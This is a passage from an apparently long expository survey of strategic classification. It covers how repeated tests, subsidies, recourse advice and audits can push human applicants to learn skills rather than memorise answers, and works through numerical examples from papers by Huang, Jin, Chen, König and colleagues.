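The effective price is at most 0.4 only if βγ is at least 0.73, so neither β nor γ can be below 0.73, however high the other is. This is equivalent to the condition for averaging several tests. A point gained by learning counts toward the equivalent of 1/(1 − βγ) tests, and it must count toward at least 1.5/0.4 = 3.75 for learning to compete with memorising. It counts toward 2.8 tests when both factors are 0.8 and 10.3 when both are 0.95.

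Some skills grow over time, because what people already know makes the next thing easier to learn. Huang and colleagues extend the result to such skills by replacing γ with the most that an extra point of skill today can raise skill at the next test. If a point today could become 1.1 points by next year, the effective price would be only 0.18 for someone with a discount factor of 0.8.

### One pass mark, taken again and again

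An effective price below 0.4 makes learning possible, but the pass marks must also be set correctly. The simplest ladder has two levels and therefore one pass mark. With no boost, a pass worth 2 at every test, and β and γ both equal to 0.95, Huang and colleagues' formulas give the following pattern for people below the mark.

| Pass mark | Skill of those who learn | Skill of those who memorise | Skill of those who do nothing |
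|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 10 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 20 | 12.3 to 20 | Nobody | Below 12.3 |
| 25 | 24 to 25 | 20 to 24 | Below 20 |
| 30 | Nobody | 25 to 30 | Below 25 |

If the pass mark is 10, someone with a skill of 9 gains a net 0.5 by learning the missing point for the first test. They forget half a point before each later test, and relearning it takes 0.75 in effort, which leaves a gain of 1.25. Discounted to the present, the whole plan is worth 24.3. If they memorise instead, they gain 1.6 from the first test, but their skill shrinks every year and they have more to memorise each time. After twelve tests, passing is no longer worth the effort, and the plan is worth only 7.8 in total. Memorising once and learning from then on is worth 24.0, slightly less than learning from the start.

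At higher pass marks, people forget more between tests and so have more to relearn. Staying at 20 takes a point of learning per test, which uses up 1.5 of the 2 that passing brings in. People with a skill below 12.3 do nothing, because passing would never make up for the effort of reaching 20. A mark of 25 produces learning that doesn't last. Someone with a skill of 24.5 learns half a point, falls back to 23.75 by the next test, memorises for four tests in a row and then gives up. At 30, everyone who responds does so by memorising.

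Theorem 3.2 in the paper establishes this pattern in general. Without a boost, everyone who responds learns if the mark is below

r(c⁻ − (1 − β)c⁺) / (β(1 − γ)c⁺c⁻),

which is 22.8 here. Between this mark and a second one, at 27.0, the people closest to the mark learn and those further away memorise. Above the second mark, everyone who responds memorises. In the one-shot job test, moving the pass mark changed who memorised but never got anyone to learn. Here the mark determines which action people choose.

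Better retention raises both of these limits without bound. More patience doesn't, because at any mark above 26.7, the effort of making up for a year's forgetting outweighs the value of passing, which is 2, however patient the person is.

A boost lets the employer set higher marks, because both limits rise by δ/(1 − γ). This is the skill that someone who stays at level 2 without any effort ends up with, where the boost exactly replaces what they forget. But marks below this skill encourage gaming. For example, if δ is 0.1, so that skill at level 2 settles at 2, and the employer sets the mark at 1.5, someone with a skill of 1.48 can memorise 0.02 points, at a cost of 0.008, and move up. The boost then raises their skill to 1.51 by the next test, and they never have to make an effort again. Huang and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that people further from the mark may learn part of the way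 and memorise the rest when marks are low and the cost of gaming is fairly high.

### How high a ladder can go

With more levels, the employer can offer further rewards for further skill. Without a boost, though, there is a limit to the skill that any ladder can sustain. Theorem 4.1 in Huang and colleagues' paper puts it below

r / ((1 − β)(1 − γ)²c⁺).

Someone at the top of the ladder, whose skill is at the highest mark, μ, must relearn (1 − γ)μ points for every test. If they let their skill slip to γμ and hold it there, they have (1 − γ)²μ fewer points to relearn each time. This saving grows in proportion to μ, but the penalty is limited because people drop by only one level per test and each level is worth r. If μ is high enough, letting skill slip is the better choice.

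This is a loose upper limit. With β and γ at 0.95 and a reward of 2 per level, it is more than 10,000 points, and the theorem gives no reason to think a ladder could get near that. The formula is more useful for comparing the two factors. Halving the share of skill that people forget quadruples the limit, while halving 1 − β only doubles it.

With a boost, the limit can disappear. Theorem 4.2 concerns the ladder with marks

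μ_l = δ(l − 1)/(1 − γ).

(The theorem itself prints l in place of l − 1, but the proof uses l − 1.) Each mark is the skill at which someone who stays at that level stops losing or gaining any. People who learn enough to reach a level therefore keep their skill there without further effort. Huang and colleagues prove that this ladder gets people to any target skill, without gaming, if three conditions hold:

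- r ≥ (1 − β)c⁺δ/(1 − γ);
- c⁻ ≥ (1 + βγ/2)(1 − βγ)c⁺;
- c⁻ ≥ βγ(1 − β²γ²)c⁺.

The first condition compares the cost of a promotion with its benefit. Neighbouring marks are δ/(1 − γ) points apart, and learning that many points costs c⁺δ/(1 − γ). A promotion brings in r at every test from then on, which is worth r/(1 − β) today. If the benefit is smaller than the cost, people stay where they are. Moving the marks closer together wouldn't solve this, because the boost would then carry people up the ladder without any learning. Huang and colleagues prove that no ladder works when the first condition fails, so a larger boost requires a larger reward.

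The other two conditions make gaming expensive enough that nobody memorises their way up the ladder to collect the boosts. They are stricter than requiring the effective price to be at most c⁻, but never by more than a factor of two.

For the job test, let β and γ be 0.95 again and let the boost be 0.1. The marks are then 2 points apart, and the sixth level requires a skill of 10. Memorising costs 0.4, which satisfies the last two conditions because they require at least 0.21 and 0.25. The employer could divide the original reward of 2 equally among the five promotions, making each worth 0.4 per test, more than the 0.15 the first condition requires. For each promotion, a programmer learns 2 points at a cost of 3 and gains a raise worth 8 in today's terms. At the top level, they forget half a point between tests and the boost restores it. With the single pass mark of 10, they had to relearn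 that half point every time.

If β and γ are both 0.9, the last condition requires memorising to cost at least 0.42. Its cost of 0.4 is below that but above the effective price of 0.29, so neither the guarantee nor the impossibility result applies. Huang and colleagues simulate a case in this gap, where learning costs 1 per point, memorising costs 0.365, β and γ are 0.8, and the boost is 0.8. The agent reaches the top of a five-level ladder in four tests by memorising. They then alternate between doing nothing, which drops them a level, and memorising to get back up. By the ninth round, the boosts have raised their skill so much that a single effort to learn keeps them at the top for good. The employer ends up with a skilled employee, but most of the tests along the way measured memorising.

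The claim that a ladder can reach any target also depends on the boost growing with every level. If the opportunities that come with promotion plateau, skill is guaranteed only up to the largest boost divided by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.95, a firm whose best training adds half a point a year could count on a skill of just under 10. Boosts that grow more and more slowly are still enough for any target if they grow without limit, for example in proportion to the square root of the level.

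### People who look only one test ahead

In these ladders, a given score always leads to the same decision. In Huang and colleagues' May 2026 paper on sequential tests, the decision also depends on chance, people don't plan ahead, and there is no boost. The paper again uses *selective classifiers*, which can decline to decide when the evidence is unclear. The classifier turns a score into an estimated probability η that the person is qualified for the next step. With probability 4η(1 − η), it declines to decide and the person stays at the same level. Otherwise the person moves up with probability η and down with probability 1 − η. At η = 0.5 the classifier never decides. At η = 0.9 someone has a 58% chance of moving up, a 36% chance of staying and a 6% chance of moving down.

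A short-sighted person cares only about the next reward. For them β is zero, so later rewards don't offset any of c⁺, and if they are free to choose, they only game. Huang and colleagues therefore compare a person who never games with one who never improves. Each chooses how much effort to make by looking one test ahead.

The ladder has to meet three requirements:

- Someone with no skill at the lowest level has a reason to start learning.
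- The skill that the never-gamer aims for rises from each level to the next.
- After a period of forgetting, the never-gamer still has enough skill for further effort to be worthwhile, whether they have moved up, moved down or stayed.

On such a ladder, the skill of a person who never improves fades to zero, so they have to fake their whole score every time. They spend most of their time around the highest level at which faking is still worthwhile for somebody with no skill. A person who never games spends most of their time near the top, and the share of time they spend at lower levels falls exponentially with distance from the top. Their skill also stays above a fixed positive minimum. If faking is worthwhile even at the top level, both people end up there, but only the person who never games is qualified.

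Huang and colleagues then show that the never-gamer is also better off on average if the steps between marks are small enough. Small steps keep the effort for each test low while skill builds up. The condition fails if gaming takes much less effort than improvement or if the reward is very large. In the simulations that vary the number of levels, the effort required is set at 0.75 for gaming and 0.80 for improvement, a far smaller gap than in the job test. The third requirement also limits the ladder's height, since people with more skill forget more of it between tests.

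The comparison is useful to someone choosing a lifelong habit, such as a student deciding whether to be someone who cheats. It doesn't show that people would choose honesty on each test. Short-sighted people wouldn't, and a patient person has other options, such as learning early and gaming later. Huang and colleagues call the restriction to short-sighted policies a major limitation. They leave open how truly optimal agents would behave, but they report simulations in which such an agent puts more effort into improving than into gaming.

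### What the sequence relies on

In the multi-level paper, Huang and colleagues describe their result as encouraging improvement "through classifier design only". The designer chooses only the marks and leaves c⁺ and c⁻ unchanged. But the marks work because of several other facts about the people, the tests and the rewards, some of which may take money or effort to arrange.

The most important difference between learning and memorising is how long they last. If a share φ of memorised points stayed useful until the next test, the argument for the effective price would apply to gaming too, and memorising would cost (1 − βφ)c⁻ per point. With β and γ at 0.95, it would again be cheaper than learning once φ exceeded about two thirds. Employees who keep a file of past questions could easily reach that share if the employer reuses most of them. Harris and colleagues' positive result also requires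 improvement to build up faster than gaming. So the employer needs new questions for every test. In the one-shot setting, new questions counted as an external instrument because they raised the cost of memorising. Someone still has to write them for a sequence of tests, where they keep that cost from falling.

An employer with a supply of new questions can also influence retention and patience by testing more often. If β and γ are both 0.8 per year, the effective price is 0.54 and no sequence of annual tests works. Testing every six months raises each factor to about 0.89 per test and lowers the effective price to 0.30, because people forget less between tests and anyone who games has to do so twice as often. The timing of tests is therefore an important part of the design, though Huang and colleagues treat it as fixed.

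The discount factor should also account for the chance that there will be another test. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 who has a 20% chance of leaving the firm each year should plan as if it were 0.76. Even with a retention factor of 0.95, their effective price of learning is then 0.42, so they memorise. A known end date has a similar effect. With β and γ at 0.95, a point has to count on at least five tests to be worth learning, so in a series of ten tests, people who keep passing would memorise for the last four. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the tests never end.

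The reward also has to recur, and people must keep passing to keep it. At a discount factor of 0.95, receiving 2 at every test is worth 40 in total. Offering 40 for passing a single test would not have the same effect, because memorising would still beat learning by 1.1 for every missing point. An employer who already has pay grades and can move people down them only needs to choose the marks. One who tests applicants once, at hiring, would have to create the grades and pay for them. Huang and colleagues count the reward as a cost to the designer in their numerical work.

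Lastly, the boost may itself be an external instrument. At the sixth level of the job ladder, it gives each programmer half a point of skill before every test, which they would otherwise have had to spend 0.75 to learn. It may cost the employer nothing if it comes from more interesting work, but if it comes from courses, the employer is paying for training. People can learn without a boost, as they did with the repeated pass mark of 10, but the guarantee of reaching any target skill requires one.

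The designer also needs good estimates of all these quantities, and simulations suggest that overestimating people's patience or retention can lead them to game the test again. When skills fade quickly, even perfect estimates don't help. If programmers forget a third of what they know between tests, the effective price of learning stays above 0.5 however patient they are. An employer who can't test them more often has to change the costs.

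## Subsidies that lower the price of improvement

An employer who tests applicants only once, or whose programmers forget too quickly, can still make learning cheaper. Jin and colleagues designed a subsidy for cases where no single published rule gets people to improve. One of their examples is cheaper tutoring for school applicants.

The designer publishes a discount together with the rule. The discount takes Δcⱼ off the cost of each unit of action j, and it applies only if the total payment to a person lies between a lower and an upper limit. Someone who chooses the actions a therefore bears a cost of

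- cᵀa − Δcᵀa, if Δcᵀa is within the limits;
- cᵀa, if it is not.

The designer wants accurate decisions and subtracts the cost of the subsidy from their value.

### The smallest discount that works

People still put all their effort into the action with the highest return, but the return now depends on the discounted cost. Let g be the gaming action with the highest return. For an improvement action j to match it, the discount must satisfy

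(Pᵀw)ⱼ / (cⱼ − Δcⱼ) ≥ (Pᵀw)_g / c_g.

Rearranging gives the smallest discount that works:

Δcⱼ = cⱼ − c_g · (Pᵀw)ⱼ / (Pᵀw)_g.

The last term is the cost of gaining the same number of points by gaming. In the job test, learning and memorising each add one point per unit, so the smallest discount is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 per point. Learning then costs the applicant 0.4 per point, the same as memorising, and the designer's recommendation breaks the tie. A slightly larger discount would make learning strictly better.

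With several features, choosing the weights well reduces the discount needed. The best weights give an action κ times the highest return available, so the smallest discount that can work is (1 − κ)cⱼ. In the classroom example, suppose cheating and copying each add 2.5 points to one mark, studying adds 1 to both, and each unit of effort costs 1. A discount of 0.2 on studying is then enough if the marks have equal weight. If only the test counted, the teacher would need a discount of 0.6.

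Jin and colleagues require the subsidy to be *individually rational*, meaning that people are at least as well off taking part as not. A discount always meets this requirement because anyone can ignore it. In the job test, an applicant 1 point short nets 1.6 by learning with the discount, the same as they would have netted by memorising. The subsidy must also be *incentive compatible*. In economics this usually means that people do best by acting as the designer intends or by reporting the truth. Jin and colleagues define it as people acting in their own interest, which their model already assumes. A third requirement, *budget balance*, applies only when an outside body runs the scheme, and that body must collect at least as much as it pays out.

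In the job test, a cash bonus for high scores pays the same for memorised points as for learned ones. The discount works because it depends on the action, not the score. Jin and colleagues set bonuses aside for a less basic reason, which is that the best bonus is too hard to compute. They also show that asking applicants how skilled they were at the start doesn't help, because a bonus based on those reports achieves nothing that a bonus based on features alone could not.

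### Whom to subsidise

An employer who cares only about correct decisions may have no reason to pay for a subsidy. When the job required a skill of 10, a pass mark of 15 already produced the right decision for everyone, so a subsidy could not make decisions more accurate. A subsidy helps such an employer when extra skill makes a person more likely to be qualified.

Suppose the pass mark is 15 and a correct decision is worth 8 to the employer. The chance of being qualified is 50% at a skill of 10 and rises faster and faster to 100% at a skill of 15. Everyone in this range memorises and passes if there is no subsidy, but the employer can use one to get them to learn the skill they lack instead.

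| Points short of the pass mark | Chance of being qualified without learning | Gain to the employer if they learn | Cost of the subsidy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.28 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 71% | 2.32 | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 61% | 3.12 | 3.3 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 |

The employer breaks even on someone 2.5 points short, so the upper limit on the payment should be 2.5 × 1.1 = 2.75. The subsidy's cost grows in proportion to the distance from the mark, but the gain grows more slowly. Learning the last point before the mark raises the chance of being qualified by 16 percentage points, while learning the point from 10 to 11 raises it by only 4. The designer therefore subsidises people near the mark first. This happens whenever the *likelihood function*, which gives the chance of being qualified at each level of skill, is convex, meaning it gets steeper as skill rises.

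The upper limit alone doesn't keep everyone else out of the scheme. An applicant 3 points short could learn 2.5 points at the discounted price and memorise the remaining half point. This would cost them 1.2, the same as memorising all three. The employer would lose, paying 2.75 for a gain of 2.45. Jin and colleagues have the designer recommend that such people keep gaming, and assume they comply because they are indifferent. The employer would therefore advise some applicants to learn and others to memorise. If the discount were slightly larger than 1.1, the applicants 3 points short would take the partial training.

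Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for convex likelihood functions, and any discount it finds gains the designer at least as much as it costs. A faster method is available if the rule also uses the true weights and people respond to it by gaming. It finds the best discount when, among those who would otherwise game, subsidising the person who falls furthest short costs at least as much as it gains. The example meets this condition, since subsidising someone 5 points short costs 5.5 and gains 4.

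If the likelihood function is concave, so that extra skill matters most at low levels, the order reverses and subsidising people further from the mark brings a higher return. The lower limit on payments could then be useful. With a lower limit of 3.3, an applicant 1 point short would have to learn 3 points, at a discounted cost of 1.2, to get any money, so they would prefer to memorise 1 point for 0.4. American credit-score data contain both cases, because the likelihood of repayment is convex at low scores and concave at high ones.

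In general, the best discount is hard to find because a small increase can bring in a large group of people. In an example from Jin and colleagues, 80% of the population is slightly too far from the mark to respond, and each of these people has a 49% chance of being qualified. The smallest effective discount does not move them, and rejecting them is correct 51% of the time. A slightly larger discount brings them all to the mark, where 70% are qualified. The share of correct decisions rises by 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.51), or about 15 percentage points, which may be worth far more than the extra cost.

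The designer's net gain can therefore rise, fall and rise again as the discount grows, so the problem is not convex. Jin and colleagues conclude that finding the best discount is NP-hard, but their proof shows only that the problem is non-convex, and some non-convex problems are easy to solve. An employer with one test and one kind of training has only three numbers to choose (the discount and the two limits) and could try a grid of values.

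### Leaving some gaming in place

The subsidy works differently in regression, where the designer predicts a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the employer uses the test score as an estimate of skill and bases pay on it, so every extra point raises an applicant's pay. Each applicant has a preparation budget of 0.8 and spends it on memorising, which adds 2 points to their score. Every estimate is then 2 points too high, and the squared error is 4.

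With a discount of 1.1 per point, the same budget buys 2 points of learning. Let α be the share of the budget that goes to learning, which the employer controls through the upper limit on payments. The squared error falls to 4(1 − α)², and the subsidy costs 2.2α. If the employer counts one unit of squared error as one unit of cost, the total is lowest at

α = 1 − 2.2/(2 × 4) = 0.725.

Applicants therefore learn 1.45 points and memorise 0.55. Removing that memorising would cost the employer 0.61 and reduce the squared error by only 0.30. Every learned point costs the same, but it reduces the squared error less when the error is already small.

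This result depends on Jin and colleagues allowing only weighted sums of the features, with no constant added or subtracted. Since every applicant memorises the same 2 points, an employer who could subtract 2 from every score would remove the error without paying for a subsidy. The employer would then have a reason to subsidise learning only if it valued skill itself, and the designer in this model values only accurate predictions.

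### Groups with unequal costs

Subsidies that make decisions more accurate can make groups less equal. Jin and colleagues measure a group's *quality gain*, which in classification is the rise in its share of qualified members. They prove that if two groups start with the same distribution of skill but one faces higher costs, a self-interested designer's subsidy widens the gap between their quality gains. The designer gets more improvement for the same money from the group with lower costs.

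In the job example, suppose learning and memorising both cost the second group 25% more, or 1.875 and 0.5 per point. The smallest discount that gets them to learn rather than memorise is then 1.375 per point. The employer gains only about 1.4 per point even from applicants very close to the mark, so subsidising this group is worthwhile only within 0.2 points of the mark. In the first group, it is worthwhile up to 2.5 points away. If skills are spread evenly, about twelve times as many people get the subsidy in the first group as in the second. Without the subsidy, everyone memorised and neither group improved, so the groups did not differ in quality gain.

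This assumes the employer can offer each group its own discount, which Jin and colleagues allow even though the decision rule may not use group membership. With a single discount of 1.1 for everyone, learning would cost members of the second group 0.775 per point and memorising 0.5, so none of them would learn.

Members of the second group can memorise up to 4 points, compared with 5 in the first group, so their acceptance rate is lower. The smallest effective discount doesn't change this. Jin and colleagues write in one proof that the subsidy has an uncertain effect on the gap in acceptance rates among qualified people, but they state in a later theorem that the designer's subsidy never narrows it.

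*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proposes an earlier subsidy, in which the designer pays a fixed share of a disadvantaged group's costs of changing their features. In that model, changing features brings people no benefit except a better chance of acceptance, so the subsidy may help them pass without making them more qualified. Jin and colleagues find that, in their own model, paying for gaming never benefits the designer.

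### When a third party pays

A government could run the subsidy instead and charge the employer for the improvement in its decisions. To balance its budget, the government must charge at least as much as it pays applicants. The employer will accept the charge only if it is no more than the extra accuracy is worth to it. Both conditions can hold whenever the employer's total gain covers the total cost of the subsidy.

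This lets the government help people whom the employer would leave out. Suppose three applicants are 1, 2 and 3 points short. The employer would subsidise the two closest to passing and keep a surplus of 0.30. The government could subsidise all three for 6.6 and charge the employer up to 6.72, using the surplus on the first two to cover the loss of 0.18 on the third. To set the charge, it would need to know how much the employer gains from better decisions, which the employer would have a reason to understate.

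The government's aim determines who benefits:

- If it wants to raise the average level of qualification, it spends the surplus where improvement costs least. Jin and colleagues show that when the groups differ only in their costs, this produces gaps at least as large as those under the employer's own subsidy.
- If it wants to reduce the gaps, it spends the surplus on the disadvantaged group. It may first have to subsidise members of the other group to raise the money, which widens the gaps it is trying to close.

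In Jin and colleagues' model, the government can close the gaps completely if it can afford to equalize the two groups' costs. This is easiest when the disadvantaged group is a small minority, because the surplus from many cheap subsidies can then fund a few expensive ones.

The government also needs to know who belongs to which group. Jin and colleagues propose giving the advantaged group's discount to anyone who does not state their group. Since the disadvantaged group's discount is at least as large, its members have no reason to hide their membership. But members of the advantaged group would gain by claiming to belong to the other one, so the scheme works only if the government can check these claims.

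Jin, Huang and Liu proposed another remedy in *Collaboration as a Mechanism for More Robust Strategic Classification* (2023). Two of them also co-wrote Huang and colleagues' paper on selective classifiers, which cites it among works that use rewards or subsidies, and again among works on "transfer mechanisms, collaborations, or recourse policies". Huang and colleagues do not specify whether its transfers go from a designer to agents or between agents. This would matter to the employer because payments between applicants need not come out of the employer's budget.

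### Who can tell that people have learned?

All of these schemes pay people according to how much they improve. Jin and colleagues write that the designer may or may not be able to observe people's actions directly. But the discount has to be based on something the designer can observe, and the employer with the job test sees only the score. An employer who could tell learning from memorising would seem not to need a subsidy, since the rule could reward learning directly.

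If the employer could verify learning, it could count each learned point as 3.75 points. Learning and memorising would then add the same number of points per unit of cost without any payment, so κ for learning would be 1, as it was for real projects in a portfolio.

Even so, a subsidy could get applicants to learn more than this rule can. Without one, no applicant will learn more than 1.33 points, however much weight the rule gives them. With a discount of 1.1, applicants will learn up to 5 points. Paying applicants 1.1 for each point they learn would be the same subsidy. So an employer who can observe learning can do without a subsidy only when applicants have little to learn.

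The usual reply to the objection is that a designer can subsidise inputs without observing what each person does with them. For example, the employer could pay a training provider to lower its fees, and would then need to know only that the course teaches programming and that the applicant is enrolled.

Whether a course teaches programming is a causal question, and Miller and colleagues showed that designers cannot avoid such questions. Jin and colleagues mention subsidising exam preparation as well as tutoring, but some exam preparation is coaching, and discounting it would make gaming cheaper. Discounts can, however, help the designer learn what an action does. Jin and colleagues suggest discounting one action at a time and measuring how people's features change, which works even for actions that no rule alone could induce. To learn whether a course raises skill as well as scores, the employer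 could subsidise it for a randomly chosen group and later compare how well people inside and outside that group do the job.

Lowering fees may also not be enough. Suppose learning a point costs 1.5, of which 0.6 is fees and 0.9 is time and effort. Even if the course were free, learning would still cost 0.9 per point, more than twice the 0.4 it costs to memorise the answers. To close the gap, the employer would have to pay applicants another 0.5 per point in cash, which would give people a reason to enrol without studying. An applicant who enrols, collects the 0.5 and memorises the answers comes out 0.1 ahead on each point, while one who studies bears a cost of 0.4.

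A larger discount would not solve this. Suppose an applicant can obtain proof of training without learning anything, at a cost of φ per point, and still collect the whole discount Δ. A provider might, for example, enrol people who never attend and share the fee with them. Faking the training and memorising the answers then costs 0.4 + φ − Δ per point, while learning costs 1.5 − Δ. The discount lowers both costs by the same amount, so people learn only if φ is at least 1.1.

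The employer could make fake enrolment more expensive by requiring an exam at the end of the course, but applicants can memorise answers for that exam too. If memorising costs 0.4 per point for each exam, the employer needs three exams with separate questions to raise φ above 1.1. With the original test, that makes four tests, the same number needed to make learning the better choice without a subsidy when the employer averaged the scores. The subsidy would still increase the number of people who learn, since learning would be worthwhile for applicants up to 5 points short of the mark, instead of only those within 1.33 points.

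## Recourse advice and audits

An employer who can't make learning easier could still give rejected applicants recourse advice, which tells them how to pass next time. It could also audit some of the applicants who passed to check how they got their scores, which would make gaming riskier.

In this section, "recourse" means the advice, but the word has other meanings in this literature. Podimata uses it for models in which every change people make is a real improvement. Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) use it for the improvement itself in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*.

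### Why ordinary advice can lead to gaming

The standard kind of recourse is a counterfactual explanation. It gives a rejected person with features x the accepted features x′ that they can reach at the lowest cost:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = accept.

Recourse advice identifies the easiest change that would get someone accepted, which is the same problem an agent solves when choosing a best response. In the job test, someone 1 point short would be told that they need one more point, and the easiest way to gain it is by memorising. The advice is useless to applicants who already know the rule, and it helps the others game the test.

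König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out untested visitors who probably have Covid. The model relies on symptoms because they predict infection well. The easiest way for a coughing visitor to get in may be to take cough drops, which change the prediction but not the infection. Causal recourse, a more careful method, accounts for how changing one feature may change others. It can still recommend cough drops, because it is also designed only to get the visitor accepted.

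A designer who wants better advice can change either the classifier or the way of choosing the advice.

### Training the classifier to leave room for improvement

Chen and colleagues change the classifier, using their division of features into improvable, manipulable and immutable. If the designer doesn't know what a feature does, it counts as manipulable.

Their cost function allows the cost of changing one feature to depend on changes in others, as long as improvable and manipulable features don't affect each other's costs. In the simplest case, changing feature k alone costs mₖ per unit, and changing each feature by aₖ costs √(Σ mₖ²aₖ²). Someone whose score is g points below the pass mark then changes feature k by

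aₖ = g(wₖ/mₖ²)/Ω, where Ω = Σ wₖ²/mₖ².

The total cost is g/√Ω. Passing is worth 2, so people respond only if g is at most 2√Ω. The same formulas describe someone who can only improve or only manipulate, if the sum covers just the improvement features (Ω_I) or just the manipulation features (Ω_M).

In the earlier example, an employer adds a test score, which applicants can raise only by learning, to a score for CV keywords. The test score has a weight of 1 and the keyword score a weight of 0.2. Gaining a point takes 1.5 units of effort by learning or 0.4 by padding the CV.

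| What applicants can change | Ω | Cost of gaining 1 point in total | Largest gap worth closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score only | 0.44 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| CV only | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.67 |

Applicants who can change both get 64% of the missing points by learning and 36% by padding. This illustrates Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1, the earlier result that any weight on a manipulable feature leads to some manipulation.

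Proposition 2 compares people who can only improve with people who can both improve and manipulate. Anyone who could pass by improving alone could also pass when free to manipulate, but the reverse is not true. An applicant 1.5 points short, for example, passes only by combining learning and padding.

Neither proposition implies that the manipulation must be large. If the employer cuts the CV weight to 0.1, padding accounts for only 12% of the gain. An employer might accept that to keep the information in the CV.

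To choose the weights, Chen and colleagues minimise

P(f(x_M) ≠ y) + λP(f(x_I) ≠ accept).

Here x_M is a person's features after the best response that changes only manipulable features, x_I is the same for improvable features, and y is the person's original label. The first term, the *manipulation risk*, is the error rate if people only manipulate. The second, the *improvement risk*, is the share of people who would still be rejected if they could only improve. (One passage in the paper prints "=" in the second term, but the training formula has "≠".) When λ is close to zero, the designer guards only against manipulation, and when λ is very large, the best classifier accepts everyone.

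The closed-form best response makes this objective easier to use. If s is a person's score minus the pass mark, that person can pass by manipulating when s ≥ −2√Ω_M and by improving when s ≥ −2√Ω_I. Chen and colleagues replace these yes-or-no conditions with smooth approximations and search for the weights numerically.

The improvement risk measures whether people could pass by improving, regardless of whether they would choose to. The improvement rates in Chen and colleagues' tests measure the same hypothetical response. In the CV example, an applicant 1 point short could pass by learning alone, so the objective gives full credit for that applicant, even though they would in fact do some padding too.

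The method also can't help with the original job test, where learning and memorising raise the same score. If the employer labels the score improvable, points gained by memorising count as improvement, but if it is labelled manipulable, the method treats learning as something to discourage.

Chen and colleagues' method is a form of classifier design, since the designer gives no advice and changes no costs. It is easy to mistake for an external instrument because they describe their aim as "constructive recourse", and Estornell and colleagues cite the paper among works that encourage recourse. Chen, Wang and Liu published a later version as *Learning to Incentivize Improvements from Strategic Agents* (2023).

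### Advice that aims at the true outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup change the advice instead, because reducing the weight on symptoms would make the hospital's predictions worse. Their method recommends the cheapest action that gives a person at least a chosen probability p of reaching the desired true outcome:

minimise cost(a), subject to P(Y = 1 after action a) ≥ p.

The method recommends only changes to causes of the outcome, so it might recommend a vaccination but would never recommend cough drops. To use it, the designer needs to know what those causes are.

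There are two versions. In the individualised version, the designer has a full causal model, with an equation for each variable, and uses everything known about the person to predict the effect of an action. In the other version, the designer knows only which variables affect which, and estimates the average effect among similar people, such as those in the same postal district. That version also requires that no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables.

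Improvement doesn't guarantee acceptance, since the classifier may fail to recognise it. But if the classifier's predicted probabilities average p after people act, and it accepts anyone above a threshold t, the chance of acceptance is at least

(p − t)/(1 − t).

If the predicted probabilities average p = 0.95, at least 90% of them must be above t = 0.5, because none can exceed 1. An accurate ordinary classifier meets the condition on averages in the second version. For individualised advice, König and colleagues propose a predictor that also uses people's features from before they acted.

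The methods were tested on simulated programmers whose skill depends on experience and education. Skilled programmers are more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but extra activity there doesn't make anyone more skilled. The table gives the results for the individualised versions with a target of 95%. Counterfactual explanations have no such target.

| Type of advice | Became skilled | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
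|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.3 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |

The refitted models were trained on the same kind of data as the original, collected before anyone acted on advice. Their lower acceptance rates therefore reflect differences between equally accurate models, not a reaction to gaming. In the Covid simulation, refitted models still accepted nearly everyone who had treated their symptoms.

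The last column shows why better advice is not enough. In König and colleagues' simulation, improvement takes about 100 times as much effort as the gaming that causal recourse recommends, though they chose the effort values themselves. A programmer who knows how the model works and wants only to be accepted would ignore advice to improve and add activity on GitHub. Likewise, telling applicants to learn rather than memorise for the job test doesn't change how much effort either takes. Advice can help people who want to improve but don't know how, or who don't know that they could game the classifier.

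### When many people follow the advice

Employers often refit their models, and many people may have acted on the recourse advice before they do. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) studies whether an updated model would still accept these people. Suppose an employer advises applicants to be more active on GitHub, and many of them use a tool that adds code automatically every day. Activity then stops predicting skill, the updated model gives it no weight, and the applicants who followed the advice face rejection again.

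If no hidden factor affects two of the variables, there are only two possible sources of this failure:

- The advice tells people to change an effect of the true outcome, such as GitHub activity.
- The original decision or the advice depends on such an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

König and colleagues illustrate the second, less obvious source with an example. Half of the applicants have a degree. All of these are active on GitHub, and 55% are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified ones are active. The employer rejects applicants with neither a degree nor activity, all of whom are unqualified, and advises them to get a degree.

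The degree makes only 18% of the people who follow the advice qualified, but afterwards they look the same as everyone else with a degree. If a fifth of the new training data comes from these people, only 43% of those with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified. The updated model therefore rejects them all, including those who had a degree from the start. This case depends on advice that rarely works. Improvement-focused advice with a target of 90% would not recommend the degree.

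König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under some common conditions, such as when relationships are linear and hidden influences add to them. In a test based on college admissions data, acceptance after a refit fell by nearly 80% for people who followed ordinary advice, but didn't change for those who followed improvement-focused advice. The test made changing an effect easier than changing a cause, so the ordinary advice was always to game the classifier.

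People who expect a refit before they reapply therefore have less reason to game. This works only if the model has a feature that distinguishes improvement from gaming. In the job test, a refit can't separate memorised points from learned ones, so the employer can only change the pass mark.

Advice can also make gaming easier by revealing what the rule rewards. Chen, Estornell and colleagues (2025) show in *To Give or Not to Give?* that designers who care only about their own gains often withhold advice for this reason, which leaves people worse off. Subsidies for following the advice make these designers more willing to give it.

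### Auditing the people who pass

Audits give people a reason to avoid gaming even if they know exactly how to do it. In Estornell and colleagues' model, people report their own features, and lying has no penalty unless they are audited. The designer announces the audit policy in advance and can run at most B audits on average. Audits always reveal the truth, and anyone caught lying loses the acceptance and pays a fine C.

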